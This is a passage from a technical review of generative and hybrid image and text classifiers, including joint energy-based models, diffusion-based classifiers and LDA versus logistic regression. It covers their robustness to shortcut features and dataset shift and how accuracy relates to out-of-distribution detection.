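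EB-JDAT makes about two and a half times as many mistakes on clean CIFAR-10 photographs as the plain classifier. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 68.3%, against 80.7% for the plain classifier. Jiang and colleagues describe its accuracy as near the original, which is fair in comparison with the first JEM. They call part of the lost accuracy an intrinsic trade-off, because training on attacked images moves probability away from clean ones. EB-JDAT's main advantage over earlier methods is speed. It trained in 32 to 67 hours on one graphics card, while they estimate some 1,400 hours for adversarial training with a million generated images. None of these experiments tests outliers or dataset shift.

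Sampling remains the main weakness of these models. According to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), later versions either keep the sampling loop or replace it with a separately trained generator, and researchers have tested these models almost exclusively on images. *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* (2026) compares ways of drawing samples in the original model.

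### One network with eleven mixing weights

Most comparisons between generative and discriminative classifiers also differ in the network, the data or both. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, used JEM to avoid this. They trained the same network on the same data and varied only the mixing weight α, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Training maximises

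$$\alpha\,\frac{\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_D\|}{\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_G\|}\,\mathcal L_G+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_D$$

where L_D is the average of log p(y|x) and L_G the average of log p(x). At α = 0 the network trains only on labels, and at α = 1 only on the images. (Bishop and Lasserre's α runs the other way.)

The fraction rescales the density gradient to the length of the label gradient. If the label gradient has length 2 and the density gradient length 200, the fraction is 0.01. At α = 0.5 each term then contributes a gradient of length 1, and at α = 0.8 the density contributes 1.6 and the label 0.4. Without rescaling, the density would dominate at almost every setting in this example, and Chang Ortega and colleagues found that hybrid training became unstable. Because the fraction changes during training, α can't be converted into a fixed weight like those used with flows. Here, α =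 0.5 is equivalent to λ = 0.01 at first, but to λ = 0.001 if the label gradient later shrinks to 0.2.

They compared the eleven models with people on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What people and models do | Best α |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic regions | Pick out the parts of an image that identify the object | 0.3 |
| Gloss | Judge how shiny a computer-generated surface looks | 0.5 |
| Shape against texture | Name an object that has the texture of another | 0.5–0.6 |
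| Errors on altered images | Name objects after changes such as noise or low contrast | 0.5–0.6 |
| Perceptual similarity | Judge which of two distorted patches is closer to the original | 0.6 |
| Uncertainty | Label CIFAR-10 photographs, some of them ambiguous | 0.8 |

The gloss benchmark shows why it matters to use the same architecture when comparing training objectives. An earlier study had found that an unsupervised generative model predicted human judgements of gloss better than a supervised ResNet, and took this as evidence for generative learning. When Chang Ortega and colleagues used a single architecture, the label-only model did better than the purely generative one. A model trained on a mixture of both objectives outperformed both, as well as the two models from the earlier study.

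The same experiment also tested whether the features retain information about the input beyond its label. The network learned to distinguish glossy surfaces from matt ones, a task that doesn't require predicting the lighting or the height of the bumps. Simple models fitted to its features could still recover both, and did so best at intermediate values of α. Adding a density term therefore preserved this extra information, but removing the label term didn't preserve more of it.

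Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape when shape and texture point to different classes. It rose steadily with α and came close to 0.7 in the best mixed models, above AlexNet and ResNet-50 but well below the human value of about 0.96. Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that a patch of fur or feathers is often enough to classify an image correctly, while a density model has to assign higher density to images that are coherent as a whole. They also ran the sampling steps on the test images before classifying them. This raised shape bias further without retraining for α of 0.3 or more, but had almost no effect at α = 0.

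The refinement removes fine texture and keeps larger forms, so the density term may act partly as a blur. In cited work, low-pass filtering the inputs of a discriminative model reproduced some of the apparent advantage of generative ones. Shape bias, which is distinct from accuracy, kept rising with α, but the best overall match with people on this benchmark, which also takes accuracy into account, came at α values of 0.5 to 0.6. Models with more weight on the density presumably followed shape more often but recognised fewer objects.

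The altered images come closest to a test of dataset shift. On these, the mixed models had higher error consistency than either extreme, meaning that they and the human participants tended to be wrong about the same images. Error consistency corrects for accuracy, so a model can improve on it while making more mistakes. Chang Ortega and colleagues write that the mixed models also generalise well under shift, but the advantage they claim over both extremes is in error consistency. Large text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion still scored higher on this measure, helped by much broader training data.

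Values of α between 0 and 1 did best on all six benchmarks, but this is weaker evidence for them than it sounds. Nine of the eleven settings lie between the extremes, so if the best setting on each benchmark were random, all six would fall in between about 30% of the time. The purely generative model also has an untrained classification layer, so it could not realistically do best on benchmarks that require a label. The gradual change in results from one setting to the next is better evidence, though it rests on only two or three training runs per setting.

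The best α also varies from 0.3 to 0.8. Chang Ortega and colleagues propose that a task needs more density training the more it depends on details of the image rather than its category. They say they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, and nobody has tested it on a new benchmark. The study didn't measure outlier detection, so an engineer couldn't use the explanation to choose α for that purpose. Agreement with people is also a different goal from correctness, since a model can match people by reproducing their mistakes.

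For the four benchmarks that use ImageNet models, Chang Ortega and colleagues reduced the computation by passing each photograph through a frozen autoencoder and training the networks on its code instead of on pixels. They still allowed up to five days on a powerful graphics card for each model. The autoencoder's features alone agreed less well with people than the mixed models did, so they don't account for the result. At α = 0, the network was also about as accurate as one trained directly on pixels. But every model in the series, including the label-only one, started from features learned earlier for reconstruction, and the density covers only the detail that those features kept.

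## Class-conditional generative models under dataset shift

JEM and the hybrid flows predict the label directly and also model the image. A class-conditional generative model learns only p(x|y) and gets the label from Bayes' rule. The score-based classifier of Zimmermann and colleagues worked this way and was less accurate than an ordinary network on images with blur and similar corruptions. But modelling the whole input should help most when a shortcut feature stops predicting the label while a core feature still does. Li, Kumar and Pathak tested generative classifiers on shifts of this kind in images and text.

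### Classifying by denoising error or by word probabilities

A diffusion model learns by adding random noise ε to a photograph x and then predicting that noise. At noise level t, the network receives

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

where ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise gets stronger. A class-conditional model also receives a label y, which should make the noise a little easier to predict if it is the right one, because it indicates what the clean photograph probably contains. To classify a photograph, the program averages the squared error over many samples of noise and picks the label with the smallest average:

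$$\hat y=\arg\min_y\ \mathbb E_{t,\varepsilon}\,\|\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,y)-\varepsilon\|^2$$

The average error stands in for −log p(x|y), which a diffusion model can't compute in a single pass. If the classes are equally common, the label with the smallest error is therefore approximately the one that Bayes' rule would choose. A photograph of a coyote might give these errors:

| Noise | Error with the label "bobcat" | Error with the label "coyote" |
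|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.300 | 0.295 |
| Moderate | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| Strong | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Average | 0.130 | 0.125 |

The errors differ far more between noise levels than between labels, so a fair comparison needs the same noise for both labels. On three of their image benchmarks, which have two classes each, Li and colleagues use 100 noise samples and try each with both labels.

For text, they train a language model that predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. Such a model normally starts every text with the same marker. They replace the marker with a token for the class, so that every later prediction can depend on the label:

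$$\log p(x\mid y)=\sum_{i}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},y)$$

Suppose the model gives the three words of a comment probabilities of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30 after the token for "toxic", and 0.02, 0.10 and 0.05 after the token for "harmless". The products are 0.0006 and 0.0001, so if the two classes are equally common, the probability that the comment is toxic is about 86%.

Both methods have to try every label, so the computation needed to classify one input grows in proportion to the number of classes. The text model needs one pass through the network per class. The diffusion model needs 200 passes for two classes with 100 noise samples each, and would need 100,000 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Testing all classes with a few samples, and then only the best candidates with more, reduces the computation. In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*,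 Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) found that such a two-stage procedure still took about 100,000 times as much computation per photograph as a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes.

In 2023, researchers began to classify images by comparing a diffusion model's denoising errors. According to Li and colleagues, an earlier study that two of them co-wrote found that a diffusion model trained on ImageNet had effective robustness on one set of difficult photographs, the first such result without extra training data. Other early studies used large text-to-image models, which were trained on far more images than an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Their robustness could have come from the extra data or from training to remove noise, as much as from the generative objective.

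### Five benchmarks with models trained from scratch

Li and colleagues trained every classifier in their main comparison from scratch to remove the effect of extra data. Two of the benchmarks are Waterbirds and CelebA, the celebrity photographs in which few blond people are men. Camelyon contains microscope images of tissue, from three hospitals for training and a fourth for testing. FMoW contains satellite images. Its test images come from a different period than its training images, and the score is accuracy in the region where the classifier does worst. CivilComments contains online comments to be classified as toxic or not, grouped by the demographic they mention.

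They chose the training settings and the stopping point using only accuracy on in-distribution data. This is realistic, because engineers seldom know in advance how the data will change, and it rules out the kind of tuning that helped Pezeshki and colleagues. The diffusion models used the default settings for image generation. The discriminative models were ResNets of three sizes, with a search over learning rates and weight decay.

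The comparison includes three methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts. Two give more weight to training examples that are hard for another network, and the third balances the classes. The table shows in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under shift. Accuracy under shift is worst-group accuracy on every benchmark except Camelyon.

| Benchmark | Standard training, in-distribution | Standard training, under shift | Best of the three methods, under shift | Generative, in-distribution | Generative, under shift |
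|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

On Waterbirds there is no trade-off, since the generative classifier gains 8 points of in-distribution accuracy and 47 points of worst-group accuracy. CivilComments shows a clear trade-off, with a gain of 8.1 points in the worst group and a loss of 10.8 points in-distribution. That loss is large for the gain, because balancing the classes raised worst-group accuracy by 4.8 points and lowered in-distribution accuracy by only half a point. On CelebA, balancing came within half a point of the generative classifier's worst-group accuracy and had higher in-distribution accuracy (94.1%).

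In plots of accuracy under shift against in-distribution accuracy for many training runs, the generative classifiers lie on the same line as the discriminative ones on Waterbirds and FMoW. Their gain under shift on these datasets, however large, is what one would expect from their in-distribution accuracy. They show effective robustness on CelebA and CivilComments, where their in-distribution accuracy is lower than that of standard training, and possibly on Camelyon, where the results are noisy. Li and colleagues also found effective robustness on two other image benchmarks, Living-17 and Entity-30. The points for the diffusion models come from successive stages of a single training run, so the plots don't show how much results vary between runs.

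The image models weren't entirely free of extra data. Each diffusion model works on a compressed code of the photograph, and the network that computes the code had already learned from other images. When Li and colleagues replaced it with a simple code based on the principal components of small patches, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. On Camelyon, accuracy under shift rose from 90.8% to 93.8%. They conclude that the pretrained encoder has no consistent effect, which is fair across the benchmarks, but it may account for 18 of the 47 points gained on Waterbirds. (The simple code may also just be worse at representing birds.)

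Training from scratch makes the comparison fairer, but in practice engineers usually start from a pretrained classifier. In a preliminary test on CelebA, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet did better than one trained from scratch, but still had lower effective robustness than the generative classifier. The main results don't include pretrained baselines for the other benchmarks.

### Why modelling the input as well did not help

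Li and colleagues suspected that the discriminative models were running out of gradient, as in gradient starvation, so they measured the average size of the gradient per example on CivilComments. In the discriminative model, the gradient from the majority of comments, where the shortcut works, soon vanished. The gradient from the minority started high but also decayed. In the generative classifier, the two groups' gradients remained similar and grew slightly throughout training.

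This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish it. A likelihood model can always raise the probability of one more example, so its gradient would persist even if it were only learning details of wording unrelated to toxicity.

Model size was another possible cause, because the diffusion model has 395 million parameters and a ResNet-50 has 26 million. Switching to a ResNet-152 didn't help on Waterbirds or Camelyon, and on FMoW only the first increase in size helped. But even the largest ResNet is much smaller than the diffusion model and has a different design. The text comparison is stronger evidence against size as the cause, since the generative classifier there had 42 million parameters and the discriminative one had 67 million. More parameters didn't always help the generative classifiers either. On Camelyon, a small one was more accurate under shift than one 5.5 times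 as large.

The most informative experiment compared three versions of the same network, all the same size, that differed only in what they were trained to predict. The discriminative version predicts the class from the comment. The second version predicts every word of the comment and then the class token, so it learns p(x) as well as p(y|x). The third puts the class token first and learns p(x|y).

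| What the text model learns | In-distribution accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| p(y\|x) | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| p(x) and p(y\|x) | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| p(x\|y) | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Adding p(x) made practically no difference. This is surprising because the last two versions differ only in how they split the joint probability p(x, y), so perfect models of it would assign the same labels wherever the class token stood. In imperfect networks, the token's position affects which errors they make. With the token at the end, the network has to learn to model the whole comment, but its prediction of the label can still depend on a few words that happen to go with that label in the training data. With the token at the start, the label is chosen by comparing the probabilities of all the words under each label, so those few words are only some of the many that contribute.

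The result counts against the idea that a joint objective reduces reliance on shortcuts just by making the network learn more about the input. The hybrid flow of Nalisnick and colleagues and JEM both combine p(y|x) with p(x), as the second version does. Flows with a Gaussian for each class are closer to the third, but the extra weight that engineers put on the label term makes them less like it. One experiment on one text dataset can't establish whether the result holds for images or other mixing weights. It also doesn't test outlier detection, where p(x) may be useful even if it doesn't change any labels.

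The table also shows the clearest trade-off in the study. When the same network is trained generatively instead of discriminatively, its in-distribution accuracy falls by 12 points and its worst-group accuracy rises by 26. But the 26-point gain overstates the advantage of generative classifiers in general. The discriminative model in the main comparison, in which each word's representation can depend on the words after it as well as those before, had a worst-group accuracy of 53.3%, about 18 points higher than the discriminative version of this network.

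A generative classifier can classify well even if it generates poor images. On CelebA, the diffusion model had already reached 90% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, when its images still had obvious flaws. Classifying by Bayes' rule only requires the likelihood to be higher for the right class than for the others, and the likelihoods themselves can be very inaccurate. Denoising error on new photographs was a better guide to accuracy than image quality, and accuracy rose as this error fell. Li and colleagues also generated an image from the same starting noise at different stages of training. The image gradually turned into a blond man, which suggests that the model was weakening the link between hair colour and gender.

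### A shortcut among bell curves

Li and colleagues use a small artificial problem to examine when the generative approach wins. The label y is +1 or −1, and an input consists of a core feature, a shortcut feature and about a thousand features of pure noise:

$$x_{\text{core}}\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma^2),\qquad x_{\text{short}}=\begin{cases}yB&\text{with probability }0.9\\-yB&\text{otherwise}\end{cases},\qquad x_{\text{noise}}\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2)$$

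In the camera-trap example, the core feature would be the animal's shape, and the shortcut would be its background. With σ = 0.15, the core feature alone classifies almost every example correctly.

The generative classifier is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits a bell curve to each class and assumes that both curves have the same spread. Its weights are

$$w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{+1}-\mu_{-1})$$

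where μ is the average of each class and Σ the covariance within a class. With unlimited data, the weight on each feature here is the difference between its two class averages divided by its variance within a class. For the core feature, this is 2/0.0225, or about 89. The shortcut has averages of ±0.8B and a variance of 0.36B², so its weight is 1.6B/(0.36B²), or about 4.4/B. Multiplying by ±B, the shortcut adds or subtracts 4.4, however large B is. The core feature contributes about ±89, so the shortcut can hardly ever change the label.

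The discriminative classifier is logistic regression without a penalty on its weights. When a linear boundary can separate the training data, gradient descent leads the classifier to the boundary with the widest margin. This boundary has the smallest weights that still put every training example's score at least a fixed amount on the correct side. A shortcut feature with large values provides a lot of margin for a small weight, so the classifier relies on it. The shortcut points to the wrong class for some training examples, but the classifier can memorise these because the thousand noise features form a different pattern in each example.

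This rough calculation assumes 100 training examples with 10 exceptions, B = 1, σ_noise² = 0.36, and noise patterns that are unrelated across examples. The widest-margin classifier then puts about 0.7 times as much weight on the shortcut as on the core feature. On new data, it is right about 93% of the time when the shortcut points to the correct label and 59% when it doesn't.

In the simulations, LDA and logistic regression had similar in-distribution accuracy, but LDA was about equally accurate on both groups. LDA put almost no weight on the shortcut with as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression needed thousands.

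A noisier core feature reverses the result. When Li and colleagues raised σ from 0.15 to 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression both in-distribution and in the minority group. The weight on the core feature falls to 2/0.36, or 5.6, while the shortcut still contributes 4.4. LDA now relies on the shortcut, and relies on it too much, because it models a feature with only two values as a bell curve. The correct contribution is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, which logistic regression would learn from unlimited data. The accuracies then follow from the bell curves:

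| Classifier, with σ = 0.6 and unlimited data | Shortcut points to the right label | Shortcut points to the wrong label | In-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature alone | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| LDA | 99.9% | 63.1% | 96.2% |
| Logistic regression | 99.0% | 84.3% | 97.5% |

Ng and Jordan found the same weakness in naive Bayes, which is less accurate when its model of the input is wrong. Li and colleagues describe LDA's advantage as a preference for features that are consistent within a class. That preference helps under dataset shift only if the core feature is more consistent than the shortcut. A camera-trap example of a noisy core feature would be a coyote photographed from all angles and half hidden by grass, but always in front of the same rock.

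They also varied the size of the shortcut and the variance of the noise, with 32 training examples. Under strong noise, the generative classifier (LDA) was more accurate both in-distribution and under shift, because the discriminative one (logistic regression) overfitted. Under weak noise, logistic regression was more accurate on both measures. In an intermediate region, logistic regression was more accurate in-distribution and LDA was more accurate under shift. The opposite combination was extremely rare.

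They place Waterbirds and FMoW in the first region, CelebA and CivilComments in the middle one, and Camelyon on the border between the two. But they did this after seeing the results, and they acknowledge that the size of the shortcut or the noise is hard to determine for real photographs, so an engineer can't yet use the diagram to choose a classifier.

### Shape bias from a blurred input

Some of the earlier enthusiasm for diffusion classifiers came from their resemblance to human vision. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers*, reported that Imagen, a text-to-image diffusion model, had a human-level shape bias, which no discriminative model had reached. It also matched people at recognising blurred images, but did poorly on images with only fine detail left. They argued that training on noisy images makes a model rely on coarse structure.

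Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, found a simpler explanation. Imagen shrinks its input to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine texture. They shrank the input to a CLIP model (a network trained to match images with captions) in the same way, and also tried blurring it, without changing the model itself. The last column of the table gives accuracy on a benchmark of altered images, such as sketches, silhouettes and photographs with noise.

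| Classifier | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.43 | 72% |
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.28 | 78% |
| CLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 75% |
| CLIP, images blurred | 0.96 | 0.37 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.99 | 0.31 | 71% |

Shrinking the images closed most of the discriminative model's gap to Imagen in shape bias and raised its error consistency above Imagen's. Similar filters raised both measures for almost all the other discriminative models tested. A model therefore doesn't need a generative objective to show human-like behaviour on this benchmark, although the experiment doesn't rule out that such an objective helps.

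Blurring made CLIP less accurate on the altered images, so neither the shape bias nor the error consistency is evidence of robustness. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible error consistency, 0.674, requires an accuracy of only 67%, because a classifier can match people's errors only by misclassifying the images they find hard. As accuracy approaches 100%, the highest possible consistency falls to zero.

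These results don't explain the gains on Waterbirds, since a blurred lake is still recognisable as water, and Wolff and colleagues tested no benchmark with a similar shortcut. But they show how much a preprocessing step can contribute to an apparent advantage of generative models. The diffusion classifiers of Li and colleagues also use such a step, which compresses each photograph from 196,608 values to a code of 4,096. A ResNet trained on the same codes would be a useful control.

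### Independent tests on ImageNet and on text

Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of generative classifier with ResNets and vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet. Besides a diffusion model, they tested a visual autoregressive model, which represents an image as a series of token maps from coarse to fine and predicts each map from the coarser ones. It can compute the likelihood of an image in one pass per class. They used 100 classes and these shifted test sets, among others:

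| Classifier | ImageNet | Art and other renditions | Sketches | Unusual views and backgrounds | Difficult photographs (ImageNet-A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.9% | 44.0% | 45.5% | 34.7% | 2.0% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 94.2% | 52.5% | 52.0% | 36.3% | 21.7% |
| Diffusion model | 90.3% | 38.3% | 53.7% | 29.4% | 16.2% |
| Autoregressive model | 89.3% | 33.1% | 34.0% | 24.5% | 10.0% |

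The diffusion model did well on sketches but worse than both discriminative networks on renditions and unusual views. Its lead over the ResNet on ImageNet-A means little, because that set contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Its lead over the transformer on sketches is also close to the sampling error, because each shifted set has about ten images per class.

Neither the autoregressive model nor a flow trained by Mackowiak and colleagues shared the diffusion model's robustness to sketches. Chen and colleagues infer that this robustness comes from learning to remove noise and not from the generative objective. The autoregressive model's result is better evidence for this than the flow's, because something in the test may have put the flow at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues measured an accuracy of only 51% for it on 100 classes, although Mackowiak and colleagues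 reported 67% on all 1,000.

They also improved the autoregressive model in two ways relevant to joint objectives. Its likelihoods were unstable because slight noise in an image's features changed 69% of the tokens without visibly changing the image. Averaging the likelihood over several noisy copies raised accuracy from 83.3% to 88.3% on ImageNet and from 36.0% to 40.4% on sketches. They then fine-tuned the model to raise each image's likelihood under the right label and lower it under a wrong one. This raised accuracy further on ImageNet, to 89.7%, and on some of the other shifted sets, but lowered it on sketches back to 36.0%.

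The final version saves time by using the coarse token maps to discard all but ten candidate classes. It needs 89 times less computation than the diffusion model, but over 1,000 times as much as a ResNet-50.

The diffusion classifier did less well in another test. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) generated images with gradually increasing snow or an increasingly cartoon-like style. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.6 points for the diffusion classifier, 7 for a transformer trained on labels and 5 for a masked autoencoder, and the gap grew as the shifts became more severe. Because the diffusion classifier requires so much computation, they tested it on only these two of their 14 shifts. Because the images are synthetic, some of the difficulty may also come from the generator.

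The ImageNet tests change the style, weather or viewpoint of ordinary photographs. In most of the benchmarks that Li and colleagues used, the training data contain a known shortcut that fails for some group in the test data. The advantage of generative classifiers therefore seems specific to such shortcuts, and the ImageNet results give little reason to expect it under other kinds of shift.

*Generative or Discriminative? Revisiting Text Classification in the Era of Transformers* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares generative and discriminative text classifiers trained from scratch on nine datasets. The largest generative models, with 12 layers, were more accurate than a discriminative network when labelled examples were scarce, but their advantage shrank as the data grew, much as Ng and Jordan had found for naive Bayes. Among single-layer networks, only the discriminative one learned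 much, perhaps because a small network lacks the capacity to model whole texts as well as classify them.

Robustness was tested by deleting a share of the words or replacing them with random ones. The table gives the share at which each 12-layer model lost a tenth of its score, so a higher figure means a more robust model.

| Text classifier | Words deleted | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 51.1% | 32.2% |
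| Autoregressive, label first | 37.8% | 28.9% |
| Autoregressive, label last | 46.7% | 22.2% |
| Text diffusion | 54.4% | 35.6% |

Label-first models did best on the worst group of CivilComments, but here the label-first model is less robust than the discriminative one. Text diffusion is the most robust, probably because it learns by restoring missing words. Image diffusion models similarly cope well with noise. Kasa and colleagues also found that the discriminative model was well calibrated at every amount of training data. Their results are compatible with the CivilComments result, because random deletion removes core and shortcut words alike without changing the link between the shortcut and the label.

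## Whether accuracy and robustness conflict across trained classifiers

Comparisons of large numbers of ordinary classifiers, most of them trained only to predict labels, usually find that the more accurate ones also do better on shifted data and outliers. This is evidence against a general conflict between accuracy and robustness, but there are exceptions, and a positive correlation across many models doesn't rule out a trade-off within one of them.

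### Accuracy under shift in thousands of models

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to the best image networks of the time. For each pair of datasets, they plotted every model's accuracy under shift against its in-distribution accuracy. They rescaled both axes with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which converts an accuracy to a position on the standard bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2). On this scale, the points often fell close to a straight line. The table shows R², the share of the variation the line accounts for.

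| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Added fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | New photographs collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, pretrained networks | New locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, networks trained from scratch | New locations | 63 | 0.536 |

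Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data only moved it along the line relating accuracy on the original distribution to accuracy under shift. Pretraining on ImageNet raised both accuracies. The pretrained networks stayed on the same line as the others for satellite images but followed a different one for camera-trap photographs. Miller and colleagues suggest that a network can learn something from ImageNet's varied viewpoints that it can't learn from a limited set of fixed cameras.

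They also show how such a line can arise. In their model, the two classes form bell-shaped clouds, and the shift multiplies the distance between their centres by α and their spread by γ. It also moves the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier in many dimensions,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy under shift})\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{in-distribution accuracy})$$

If α/γ = 0.7, a classifier with 90% in-distribution accuracy has about 81.5% accuracy under shift, and one with 99% has about 94.8%. The random movement hardly affects accuracy because, in many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the one the classifier uses.

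The correlation was weaker for some shifts. With Gaussian noise added to CIFAR-10, R² was 0.44, but it was 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the photographs. On Camelyon, which contains tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital.

### When higher accuracy means lower accuracy under shift

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at Camelyon. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seeds, froze the encoders and retrained the last layers for one to ten passes through the data. Repeating this with ten new seeds gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every network, more passes slightly raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital.

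Teney and colleagues trained another 24,000 last layers to cover a wider range of behaviour. They trained them in groups of 24, with a penalty that made the layers in each group rely on different features. Among these classifiers, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with in-distribution accuracy and then fell. The decline disappeared when they pooled all ten networks and plotted only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes. A survey of only fully trained models can therefore miss the trade-off.

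Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns to some extent on four of five other datasets. The trade-off was clear on Waterbirds and on abstracts of scientific preprints from different years. On CivilComments, it was pronounced when they fine-tuned the whole network but minimal when they trained only the last layer. It was small on yearbook portraits. On hospital readmissions, accuracy and robustness were mostly positively correlated. The trade-off therefore occurs in real data, but Teney and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how often.

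They attribute the trade-off to shortcut features. For linear regression, they prove that adding a shortcut feature lowers the in-distribution loss but raises the loss under shift if the feature's relation to the label changes enough. An engineer who keeps only the model with the highest in-distribution accuracy may therefore discard the most robust one.

Wrong training labels can also reverse the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on coloured digits until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. The correlation was positive when few labels were wrong and negative when many were. They then trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the geographic region was a shortcut for predicting the label, corrupting each label with a probability of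 one half. The correlation was negative among networks that fitted all the corrupted labels. It was positive when the labels were clean, and also when early stopping, stronger regularisation or a smaller network prevented a perfect fit to the noisy labels.

An invented example shows how memorising wrong labels can do this. Suppose a linear classifier usually gives the right class a margin of 2, but has also put a weight of 0.01 on each of 1,000 irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels. If these features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, their combined effect on the margin has a standard deviation of only 0.32, so in-distribution accuracy hardly suffers. But a shift that moves each of them by 0.3 in the direction that reduces the margin lowers it from 2 to −1, and the classifier predicts the wrong class.

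If the same movements had random signs, their combined effect would have a standard deviation of only 0.09. The main difference between the two theories is that Miller and colleagues assume the direction of the shift is independent of the classifier, while Sanyal and colleagues assume it opposes the classifier's weights on irrelevant features. Sanyal and colleagues argue that slight opposition is enough, which is true if the classifier uses enough of these features. More data can make the problem worse, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. But the satellite experiment corrupted labels with a probability of one half, which is extreme, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in an ordinary dataset.

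### Better classifiers and unknown classes

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, measured how accuracy relates to outlier detection. They trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and used the others as outliers. On the standard small benchmarks, in-distribution accuracy and the outlier detection score correlated at 0.95. They then tested several families of ImageNet networks on 1,000 unknown classes similar to the known ones and 1,000 less similar ones. The correlation was 0.88 for the similar classes and 0.63 for the less similar ones. Within the ResNet family, the corresponding correlations were 0.99 and 1.00.

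Vaze and colleagues improved a plain classifier with longer training, stronger data augmentation and label smoothing. On TinyImageNet, this raised the detection score based on label confidence from 57.7% to 82.7%. Using the largest logit instead gave 83.0%, while a published joint model of a classifier and a normalizing flow had scored 79.3%. Over six benchmarks, the improved classifier's average works out at 94.6%, against 93.4% for the joint model. Part of the reported advantage of joint objectives may therefore come from comparisons with poorly trained classifiers. However, the two models were trained differently, and Vaze and colleagues could not reproduce the joint model's score with their shorter training.

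They explain the correlation through calibration, arguing that a classifier with lower test error should also have more accurate confidence. This explains only part of the correlation, because calibration concerns inputs that have a correct label, and outliers have none. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) discusses another explanation from earlier work, that detectors mainly separate outliers from photographs the classifier gets right and confuse them with photographs it gets wrong. Suppose a detector scores 95% against correctly classified photographs and 50% against misclassified ones. If the classifier is 70% accurate, the detector's overall score is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 50% = 81.5%. If the classifier is 90% accurate, the overall score is 90.5%, although the detector has not improved on either group.

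Later benchmarks support the correlation, but only within limits. In *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023), accuracy was the factor most closely correlated with how well classifiers detected unknown classes, with rank correlations of 0.6 to 0.73 at most levels of difficulty. Li, Lu and colleagues found a nearly linear relation for ImageNet networks of low to medium accuracy, but much more scatter from about 75% accuracy upwards, where the pretraining data mattered more. *One Model, Many Behaviors* reports that detection performance, averaged over many methods, first rises with accuracy and then falls. The pattern depends on both the detector and how the classifier was trained, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to choosing among the best classifiers.

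### Large pretrained encoders

Some of the best detectors now use encoders trained on very large unlabeled image collections. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares several such encoders, along with others trained on images and captions, using ImageNet as the normal data. DINOv2, a successor to the joint-embedding method DINO, did best by a wide margin, with a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training examples. It beat the masked autoencoder, so its advantage did not come from learning to reconstruct pixels.

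Fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet labels worsened outlier detection on three of the four test sets. Training on labels can therefore remove useful information even from a very good encoder. Freezing the encoder and training a separate classifier on its features avoids this.

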